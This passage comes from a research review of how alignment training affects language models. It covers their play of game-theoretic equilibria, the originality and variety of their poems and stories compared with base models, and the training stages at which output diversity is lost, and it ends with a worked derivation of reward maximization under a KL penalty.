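They conclude that the models can play equilibrium strategies but the override suppresses them. Their results support this only for the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual labels. They also tested the models on 48 random games with neutral labels, where nothing should trigger the override. The best model came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, and Llama-3-70B did so in none. In the 12 games whose only equilibrium is a mixed strategy, no model came close to it. The adjustment that controlled cooperation also had no reliable effect in matching pennies, so the override is a poor explanation for the models' failure to play mixed strategies.

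Models may also fail to use information in their internal state about an opponent. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, 2026) had three open models play repeated two-move games against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. Always playing the same move is a best reply to such an opponent, so the model does not need to randomize. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal state just before it moved. Playing the best reply to that estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

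Part of the problem was that the models favoured the letter A. They usually gave the best move a high probability when it was labelled A, but often a much lower one when it was labelled B. Foster's models had similar preferences when they answered without reasoning.

### Is post-training responsible?

Most of this evidence shows a weakness in aligned models but does not show what causes it. Foster, Yang and Zhang, and Zheng and colleagues tested no base models, and Gu and colleagues ran the patrol game only on post-trained Gemini models.

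Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that in the base version of Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating rose to about 99% in the late layers and did not fall back. The override therefore comes from pretraining, and post-training weakened it and moved the model closer to equilibrium. This does not fit a simple account in which alignment makes play worse, but the result comes from one pair of models in a game that requires no mixing, and it was measured in the models' internal states rather than in complete games.

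Sobotka and colleagues also checked base versions of their models and found broadly similar behavior, so post-training alone probably does not explain why models make poor use of what they know about an opponent. Neither comparison tests whether a base model can play a mixed strategy.

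## Do base models write more original poems and stories?

Base models probably write more original poems, but the only direct evidence is one small experiment. Their stories also differ more from one attempt to the next. But judges tend to prefer aligned models' writing, and most studies of creative writing don't test base models.

### Four poetry contests

West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 models for four-line poems on everyday topics. They compared the 70B base model with Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full, leaving out the 8B models because those were worse at the task. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), they took five random poems from each model. Workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred, with a separate task for each question. The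 four topics and three questions made 12 contests, each with 15 poems and 60 judgments, for a total of 720 judgments.

West and Potts ranked the poems with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each poem has a strength *s* and poem A beats poem B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). They ordered the poems by the strengths that best fit the 60 judgments, and the strongest poem won the contest for its language model.

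| Model | Originality contests won | Pleasantness contests won | Preference contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, / Dance through my receptors within". The poem that workers found most pleasant, by Llama-Instruct, begins "Rich aroma fills the air / As morning dawns, with coffee's care".

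Workers showed no detectable preference for poems they found original, but they probably did prefer poems they found pleasant. Averaged over the four topics, the rank correlation with preference was −0.08 for originality and 0.34 for pleasantness. With 15 poems per contest, chance alone would typically move such an average about 0.13 away from zero. West and Potts suggest that aligned models write pleasant poems because preference tuning rewards whatever raters prefer.

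### How strong is the evidence from the contests?

If all three models were equally likely to win, the base model would win all four originality contests about 1.2% of the time (1/3 to the fourth power), so luck is an unlikely explanation. Its failure to win any of the four pleasantness contests is weaker evidence, because that would happen by chance about 20% of the time. But the base model's poems also had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, so workers seem to have liked them less.

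A contest rewards a model's best poem, which favors a model whose poems are uneven. Suppose the three models' originality scores followed bell curves with the same average, but the base model's scores were twice as spread out. The base model would then write the most original of the 15 poems about 70% of the time and win all four contests about a quarter of the time. West and Potts defend judging by the best poem, saying that people usually judge art that way. This standard suits an editor who can choose from twenty poems, or from many more, as the editors of *I Am Code* did, but someone who asks for a single poem gets a typical one.

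Repetition may also explain why Llama-Instruct lost the originality contests. Three of its five coffee poems open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with the word "Softly". A worker who judged several pairs could have found a poem unoriginal because earlier ones opened the same way, even though it would have seemed fresher alone.

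The workers were also not literary judges, and they compared each poem only with the others in the contest. The base model's winning poem about sleep uses "thy" to address sleep and complains of "the world's cares", like a nineteenth-century sonnet. It stands out among 14 modern poems, but a reader of Romantic poetry might call it the least original.

### Originality, variety and quality

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides creativity into diversity, quality and novelty. Quality is how well an answer does what the task requires, and novelty, or originality, is how far a text departs from what is already common. Novelty differs from diversity because a model can write many different stories that are all ordinary, or write one very original story again and again.

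The poetry contests measure how original crowd workers find single poems. Another measure for single texts is how predictable their sentences are. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, applied it to 28 open models and two collections of professional short stories, one of them from *The New Yorker*. Sui gave each model a story up to a certain sentence and had it write the next one. Sui then used the same model's token probabilities to calculate the average surprise per token of its sentence and of the author's. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability.

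Professional writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models'. Post-training widened this difference, which was larger for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for their base versions. Base models also wrote more predictably than people did.

Part of this difference is built into the method, because a model draws its own sentence from the very probabilities that it then uses to score it. Text from almost any other source would look more surprising. To reduce the problem, Sui also calculated

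log P(sentence | story so far) − log P(sentence),

which shows how much the preceding story raises the sentence's probability. The story raised it more for models' sentences than for authors', which suggests that models more often write what the story leads one to expect. This measure removes the effect of common wording, but the model still has some advantage because it picked its sentence to suit the story by its own probabilities. Sui also checked the results with a separate model as the scorer.

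More surprising text tended to receive higher quality scores, with diminishing benefits at the extremes. Adding randomness by raising the temperature doesn't necessarily improve a story, however, because it makes improbable text more likely, whether that is a good plot twist or a nonsensical word.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Alignment can improve each story while making a model's stories more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared base and aligned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In one test, each model wrote 16 stories for each story idea taken from the WritingPrompts collection.

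To measure variety, they calculated an effective number of different stories, called the Vendi score. A separate network turns each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding. The similarities between the 16 embeddings form a table with 16 rows and columns. Dividing the table by 16 and finding its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1, gives

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

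The score is 1 if all the stories are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. If eight stories were copies of one text and the other eight were copies of an unrelated one, the score would be 2.

The base model scored 6.9, while the final aligned models, one of which reasons before answering, scored about 2.6. Yet the aligned models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the stories, and it may favor the polished style that aligned models share. But a result this lopsided probably reflects a real difference in quality, at least in coherence and in following the story idea.

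The sampling settings may have put the base model at a disadvantage. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although Olmo 3's developers recommend 1.0 for the base version. A low temperature often makes base models repeat themselves, which would make their stories worse. It also reduces variety, so the base model might score higher than 6.9 at its recommended setting.

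The similarity between the aligned models' stories did not come simply from repeated words. In the reasoning model, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A third measure, based on whether stories contradict each other, suggested that the aligned models' stories still described different events. Someone reading several of them would probably notice the same themes and atmosphere before any repeated sentences.

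Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. These kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it. Their training did not reward good stories. In this experiment, stories improved only in the models that became less varied.

### How many different answers does a model give?

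In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured variety in 20 aligned models, using 1,100 requests that each had many acceptable answers. They wrote 100 of the requests and took the rest from conversations with ChatGPT. Some requests were for stories, poems or riddles, and others were for recommendations, facts or random choices. Each model answered every request ten times at temperature 1.

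Two answers count as different if someone who has read one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The researchers labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it to the rest. The model's labels matched human labels on 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

A second score, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability *p* = 0.8, and that repeated answers are worthless:

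utility = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*¹⁰) × Σ *p*^(*i*−1) × *u*ᵢ,

where *i* runs from 1 to 10 and *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a ten-point scale, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score only 2.24 out of 10.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
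| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. Llama-3.2-1B gave the largest number of different answers, but Gemma-2-2B had much higher utility because its answers were better.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 requests they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, the researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. GPT-4o's suggestions included Silver Mist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

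This compares a group of people with repeated answers from one model. It is the right comparison for a service that answers thousands of people, who would otherwise have thought of different names. It is less useful for judging whether a model is more repetitive than one writer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person asked repeatedly for the best car of 2023 would probably name the same car every time.

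Models can compare very differently on variety when each gives several ideas in one reply. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models this way on eight tasks, including writing stories, finding unusual uses for a bottle and solving programming problems without common techniques. On their diversity scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.534, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B at 0.509. In NoveltyBench, however, the 8B model gave more than twice as many different answers as the 70B model.

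Differences between the tasks probably explain the reversal. Some of Hou and colleagues' diversity scores measure variety within a single reply, such as a list of ten unrelated nouns. There, as in a list of random numbers, a model can avoid repeating ideas it has already written. In NoveltyBench, the model writes each answer without access to the others.

Originality scores were harder to interpret. Models that did well on one measure of novelty often did poorly on another, and scores for surprising short stories and unusual programming solutions had a correlation of −0.25. A single "creativity score" therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Newer models generally scored higher overall, with DeepSeek-V3 first at 0.695, but some measures give higher scores to text that differs from older material, which may favor models with more recent training data.

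Neither NoveltyBench nor CreativityPrism compares base models with their aligned versions, so they show how varied or original aligned models are, but not whether alignment changed that.

### Do different models write the same things?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models often fails to give people more variety, because different models converge on similar answers. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they analyze in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

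They compared the answers' embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in descriptions of an iPhone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

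*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two metaphors about time share a subject and a format even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

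Some convergence remains after this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues say in a revised version of their paper that the unrelated answers only give a sense of the scale and are not a matched baseline.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for one, a plot of the answers showed two main clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. Many rarer images, such as glaciers and candles, also appeared, and some answers used more than one image. In answers from 43 of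 the original study's models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

So one idea dominated, with many less common alternatives, which does little to show that the models are original. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so most topics would have been less striking examples.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. If 80% of people would do the same, the models' answers lack diversity but match human writing fairly well. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of models' answers but no human answers to compare them with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but excluded them because they suspected that most came from language models. Any new attempt to measure how original people are will face the same difficulty.

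### Elara, Elias and Leo

Character names are easier to compare than ideas because two names either match or don't. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, counting different modes of the same model separately. The models included GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

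When the models chose names freely, a model's most common name belonged to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. The researchers also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *c*ᵢ is the number of characters with name *i* and *N* is the total number of characters. It averaged 7.3%, or about one pair in 14.

Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common character names in the models' stories in all four languages. The names' popularity in real life does not explain this. Leo was the name of 16.6% of the characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of babies born in France. In the other three languages, none of the five most common character names was among the five most popular in official name registers.

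All the stories had to include five given pictures or words in a fixed order, which made similar plots inevitable, but the request didn't require particular names. Reasoning before writing did not make the names more varied. When told to avoid their 20 favorite names, models mostly switched to new favorites, as they did when forbidden to choose 42 in the random-number test. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, named 44 characters Hemlock.

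Calling a heroine Elara doesn't make a story worse, but the repeated name is a problem for a magazine that receives hundreds of such stories or a company that generates them in bulk. Plots repeat too. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which plot elements recurred across models' stories, while human writers rarely recreated each other's plots.

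Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not test whether base models also overuse these names. But they cite research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one cliché, a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to stories in an open model's post-training data.

### What expert readers prefer

The preferred writing can depend on who judges it. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs, and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The same 28 writers and 131 people recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing who had written them.

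When the models had only instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. The other judges consistently preferred the AI passages. They tended to praise clear, easy-to-follow writing, while the experts paid more attention to voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* describes a 2024 study led by Chakrabarty in which experts were also critical, and models' stories passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than those of successful professional authors.

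This matters for the poetry contests because West and Potts also recruited their judges through Prolific. Professional poets might value the base model's odd images more than those judges did, or dismiss them as incoherent. None of the studies with expert readers included a base model, so there is no way to tell.

After Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts changed their minds and preferred the AI passages in 62% of comparisons. More training can therefore remove the flat style that experts dislike. But the task was to sound like a particular author, so the result shows that models can learn to write well in someone else's style, which is different from writing something original.

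## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning can both make a model's answers less varied. Which one reduces variety more depends on the training data, the task and how much variety remains when each stage begins. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually has a smaller effect.

### SFT compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning.

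RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To find out whether the reward model alone explained this, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. The summaries they kept varied from post to post about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, or more, so the RLHF training itself contributed to the similarity.

Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied, even though the penalty keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model and so might be expected to preserve variety.

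The experiment did not include the base model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF when models followed general instructions, possibly because their measures work best on short texts.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect these two kinds of variety differently. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

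### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the base model as well as every later stage. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Besides the base model, there were three groups:

- **Think**, which reasons in writing before it answers (three versions, after SFT, DPO and RLVR)
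- **Instruct**, which answers directly (three versions, after the same stages)
- **RL-Zero**, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (six versions with different rewards or lengths of training)

Each version answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers removed any written reasoning, converted the answers to embeddings **e** and calculated semantic diversity as the average distance between them:

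D = 1 − (2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))) × Σ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ),

where *K* is 16 and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. D is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. It averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Group | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
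|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model that had already been through SFT. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%. The 38% loss for Instruct is therefore the net effect of one round of SFT that removed most of the variety and another that restored some of it.

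Since both rounds used the same method, the data probably explains the difference. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think. The 2.2 million examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who want variety not to rely on only one or two models for their examples.

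However, the two datasets differ in other ways. The Instruct examples leave out the reasoning and include requests to use software tools, and retraining a model that has already lost variety may have its own effects. Variety increased on 13 of the 15 tasks but fell on a test of following precise instructions and on a set of requests from real users.

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which already had little before DPO. The two models' preference data also differed, so this comparison is confounded too.

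The RL-Zero models may have stayed varied partly because most of them learned little. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 56% and the final Think model 93%. But after longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about two thirds of the problems in a programming test, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its answers were also slightly more varied than the base model's, so reinforcement learning can teach a skill without making a model's answers more alike overall.

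The low sampling temperature of 0.6 does not explain the losses of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model at its recommended settings, its average diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.37, so the main results slightly understate how much variety post-training removed.

### Does written reasoning make answers more alike?

The Think models might give similar answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. They report that variety did not recover and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

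Their figures support this for 12 of the 15 tasks. Across those tasks, the final Think model's average diversity was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, compared with 0.313 for the base model.

The three summarizing tasks are an exception. Without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 and 0.092 to 0.167 on two sets of news articles. The summaries also became much worse. On the first set of news articles, a language model judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it.

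Switching off a reasoning model's reasoning therefore does not generally make its output more varied. The model had not been trained to answer with an empty reasoning section, so some of the extra variety in the summaries may come from mistakes.

### Narrow examples and too much training

The Olmo 3 results suggest that varied examples help, and a more direct experiment supports this. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on either varied or similar examples during SFT, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. In 32 attempts at each of 3,822 problems, the models that had started with varied examples worded their correct solutions in more varied ways. The measure counts shared pairs of neighboring words, so it does not show whether these models also used more methods of solution.

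The amount of SFT also matters. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three versions of a model on a mathematics test. The last column shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when the model had several attempts at each problem instead of one.

| Amount of SFT | Token entropy | Solved at first attempt | Gain from more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 |
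| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 |
| Excessive | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 |

Moderate SFT lowered the entropy of the model's next-token predictions compared with little SFT, but extra attempts became more useful. Continuing to excessive SFT barely improved accuracy and made extra attempts less useful. Some concentration of probability is therefore harmless or even helpful, and the model loses variety when training continues after it has stopped improving.

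SFT, DPO and RLHF can all narrow a model if the training examples always favor the same kind of answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The examples always favored one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

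With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the favored side when the prompt did not ask for either. Under SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and in answers the models gave in their own words.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it. They often could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. One-sided training can therefore affect what a model can do on request as well as what it does by default.

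### What happens to random sampling

These experiments measure how varied or one-sided a model's answers are. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* instead tracks how closely the answers match a stated distribution over the course of training. Jang and colleagues asked the model from each training stage of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, to sample from five stated distributions, and calculated the average total variation distance (TV) from the targets.

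| Stage | Average TV | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| SFT | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Sampling got worse at every stage, by about the same amount at SFT and DPO. The decline at RLVR is less certain, because when Jang and colleagues repeated a similar comparison on other models with a different random seed, the averages changed by as much as 0.04.

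Models can lose variety without preference tuning. According to its public description, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 went through SFT but not RLHF, yet it sampled much less accurately than its base version. Early reports also described mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had not been through RLHF either.

More training does not necessarily make sampling worse. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing to pretrain a Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, with a focus on code. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. So the harm seems to come from what models learn in post-training rather than from the amount of training.

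Jang and colleagues also tested the effect of post-training by adjusting its strength. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to find what tuning had changed, then added a multiple α of that change back to the base model:

θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base).

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between apply part of the change made by tuning, and 1.25 exaggerates it. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so any difference in the answers had to come from the weights.

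| Model | TV at α = 0 | TV at α = 1 | TV at α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

TV rose with α in both models, and so did the probability of the most likely answer, from 40% to 55% in OLMo-2 and from 59% to 95% in Qwen2.5. Pushing the weights beyond their trained values could also damage a model in general, and OLMo-2 did get worse faster between α = 1 and 1.25 than between 0 and 1. However, general damage would more likely have scattered the answers than concentrated them.

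Varying the strength of the weight change while holding the prompt constant gives stronger evidence of cause than comparing two finished models. It does not show which stage of post-training causes the loss of variety in Qwen2.5, because the weight change combines all the stages.

### How much is due to the chat template?

Developers usually introduce the chat template at the SFT stage, so researchers who use the template only with aligned models can mistake its effect for a loss of variety during SFT. Yun and colleagues found that removing the template made stories from several tuned models, including Tulu-SFT, much more varied.

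The template matters less for random sampling. When Jang and colleagues gave the tuned Qwen2.5 the base model's prompt, about three quarters of the increase in TV remained, so that much is due to the changed weights. The rest is due to the prompts, which differed in both the template and the worked examples.

No one has published the same calculation for stories, where the template could matter more. The template is less likely to distort comparisons between the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions, as long as all three receive the same one.

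### Why there is no single stage

In the Olmo 3 Think models, SFT caused nearly all the loss of variety and reinforcement learning slightly reversed it. In OLMo-2, sampling got worse at every stage. These results are compatible because the models, data and measured properties differ.

Diversity and fidelity can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but starts out giving each answer half the time. If training moves it to the correct split, diversity falls (entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.88 bits) but fidelity improves (TV drops from 0.20 to 0). If training continues until the model always answers A, both get worse, with entropy falling to 0 and TV rising to 0.30.

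The stage at which variety is lost also depends on the task, even within one model. The next table shows changes in the Instruct model's semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | −73% | −4% | 0% | 23% |
| Predicting a program's output | −9% | −63% | −3% | 26% |
| School mathematics | −39% | +21% | −37% | 45% |
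| Writing stories | −49% | −9% | −4% | 37% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety in short programs and stories, while DPO caused most of it in predictions of a program's output. In school mathematics, DPO restored some variety, but RLVR then removed more than DPO had restored. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is usually an improvement.

The Think model's answers became more alike in meaning, but their wording became more varied on most of the open-ended tasks. A researcher who counted only repeated phrases could therefore conclude that post-training had increased variety.

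Each stage starts with the model the previous one produced. If SFT has already made a model's answers nearly identical, DPO will seem to remove little variety, even if it would have removed much more from the base model. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to apply each one separately to the same base model, with data as similar as possible. Neither the Olmo 3 nor the OLMo-2 comparison does this.

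### Tracing one cliché to the training data

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) tried to trace a particular habit to its source, which averages cannot show. The study collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a reasoning version of Olmo, using simple requests such as "Write a story." More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character named Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of them.

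These words are rare in published fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. The words were also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's post-training data, which is public. Of the 78,958 stories they found, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was higher in the data for later stages.

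| Stage | Stories in the data | With at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues say this traces the cliché all the way to its source, but the original study's conclusion is more cautious. A model that matched its post-training stories would use one of the 11 words in about 4% of its own stories, not 88%. The data therefore show where Olmo 3 could have learned the cliché, but not why it became so dominant. They also don't show where the cliché began, because other companies' models wrote some of Olmo 3's training examples and may already have used it too often.

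Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or sexually explicit, so a model that avoids both has fewer kinds of story to imitate, and stories about lighthouse keepers are a safe choice. Hamilton and Mimno did not test this explanation by retraining a model without the 3,053 stories.

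An easier check would be to look at the rejected stories in the DPO data. The researchers counted only the preferred story in each pair, so their figures do not show whether the lighthouse stories tended to be preferred. If the 11 words are equally common in preferred and rejected stories, DPO did not directly train the model to use them more often.

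## Why would alignment training concentrate a model's answers?

Alignment training rewards a model for good answers, not for varied ones. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the rest, the model gets the most reward by giving that answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but at common settings this often does little to preserve variety. Raters' preference for familiar text, the way training updates work and narrow example data can all concentrate answers further. These explanations cover much of the evidence, but they do not easily explain why tuned models, when asked for a random number, often settle on one that their base versions did not favor.

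### Grading one reply at a time

Let π(*y*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y*, and R(*y*) the reward for it. The expected reward is

E[R] = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*).

A model's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for its possible answers, so it cannot exceed the largest of those rewards. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the best answer. If several answers tie for best, any mixture of them gives the same expected reward.

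Suppose a user tells a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a grader gives 0.7 points for each A and 0.3 for each B. A model that follows the instruction averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.7. If the grader instead gives one point for either letter, every mixture averages one point, including all As. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so no way of scoring single replies makes 70/30 the only best mixture, and the grader would have to look at many replies together.

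Pretraining doesn't have this problem because its penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed, is not linear. A model certain of A would receive an infinite penalty the first time the text continued with B.

The same reasoning applies to games. Against an opponent with fixed move probabilities, some single move earns at least as much on average as any mixture. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't teach a model to mix moves unless its opponents adapt to its habits.

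Ties are common in open-ended requests. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked 100 times to name a shade of blue and gave only 18 different ones, although many others would have been just as good. Linearity alone does not explain this repetition. Either the rewards differed slightly, or something in the training process favors some answers over equally good ones.

### What the KL penalty changes

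In RLHF, developers normally subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The model then maximizes

J = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best solution, define a new distribution

G(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(*y*) and substituting the result into J gives

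J = β log Z − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / G(*y*)).

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and G. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is largest when π equals G. For any two answers *a* and *b*, Z cancels and the odds at the optimum are

G(*a*)/G(*b*) = [π_ref(*a*)/π_ref(*b*)] × exp((R(*a*) − R(*b*))/β).

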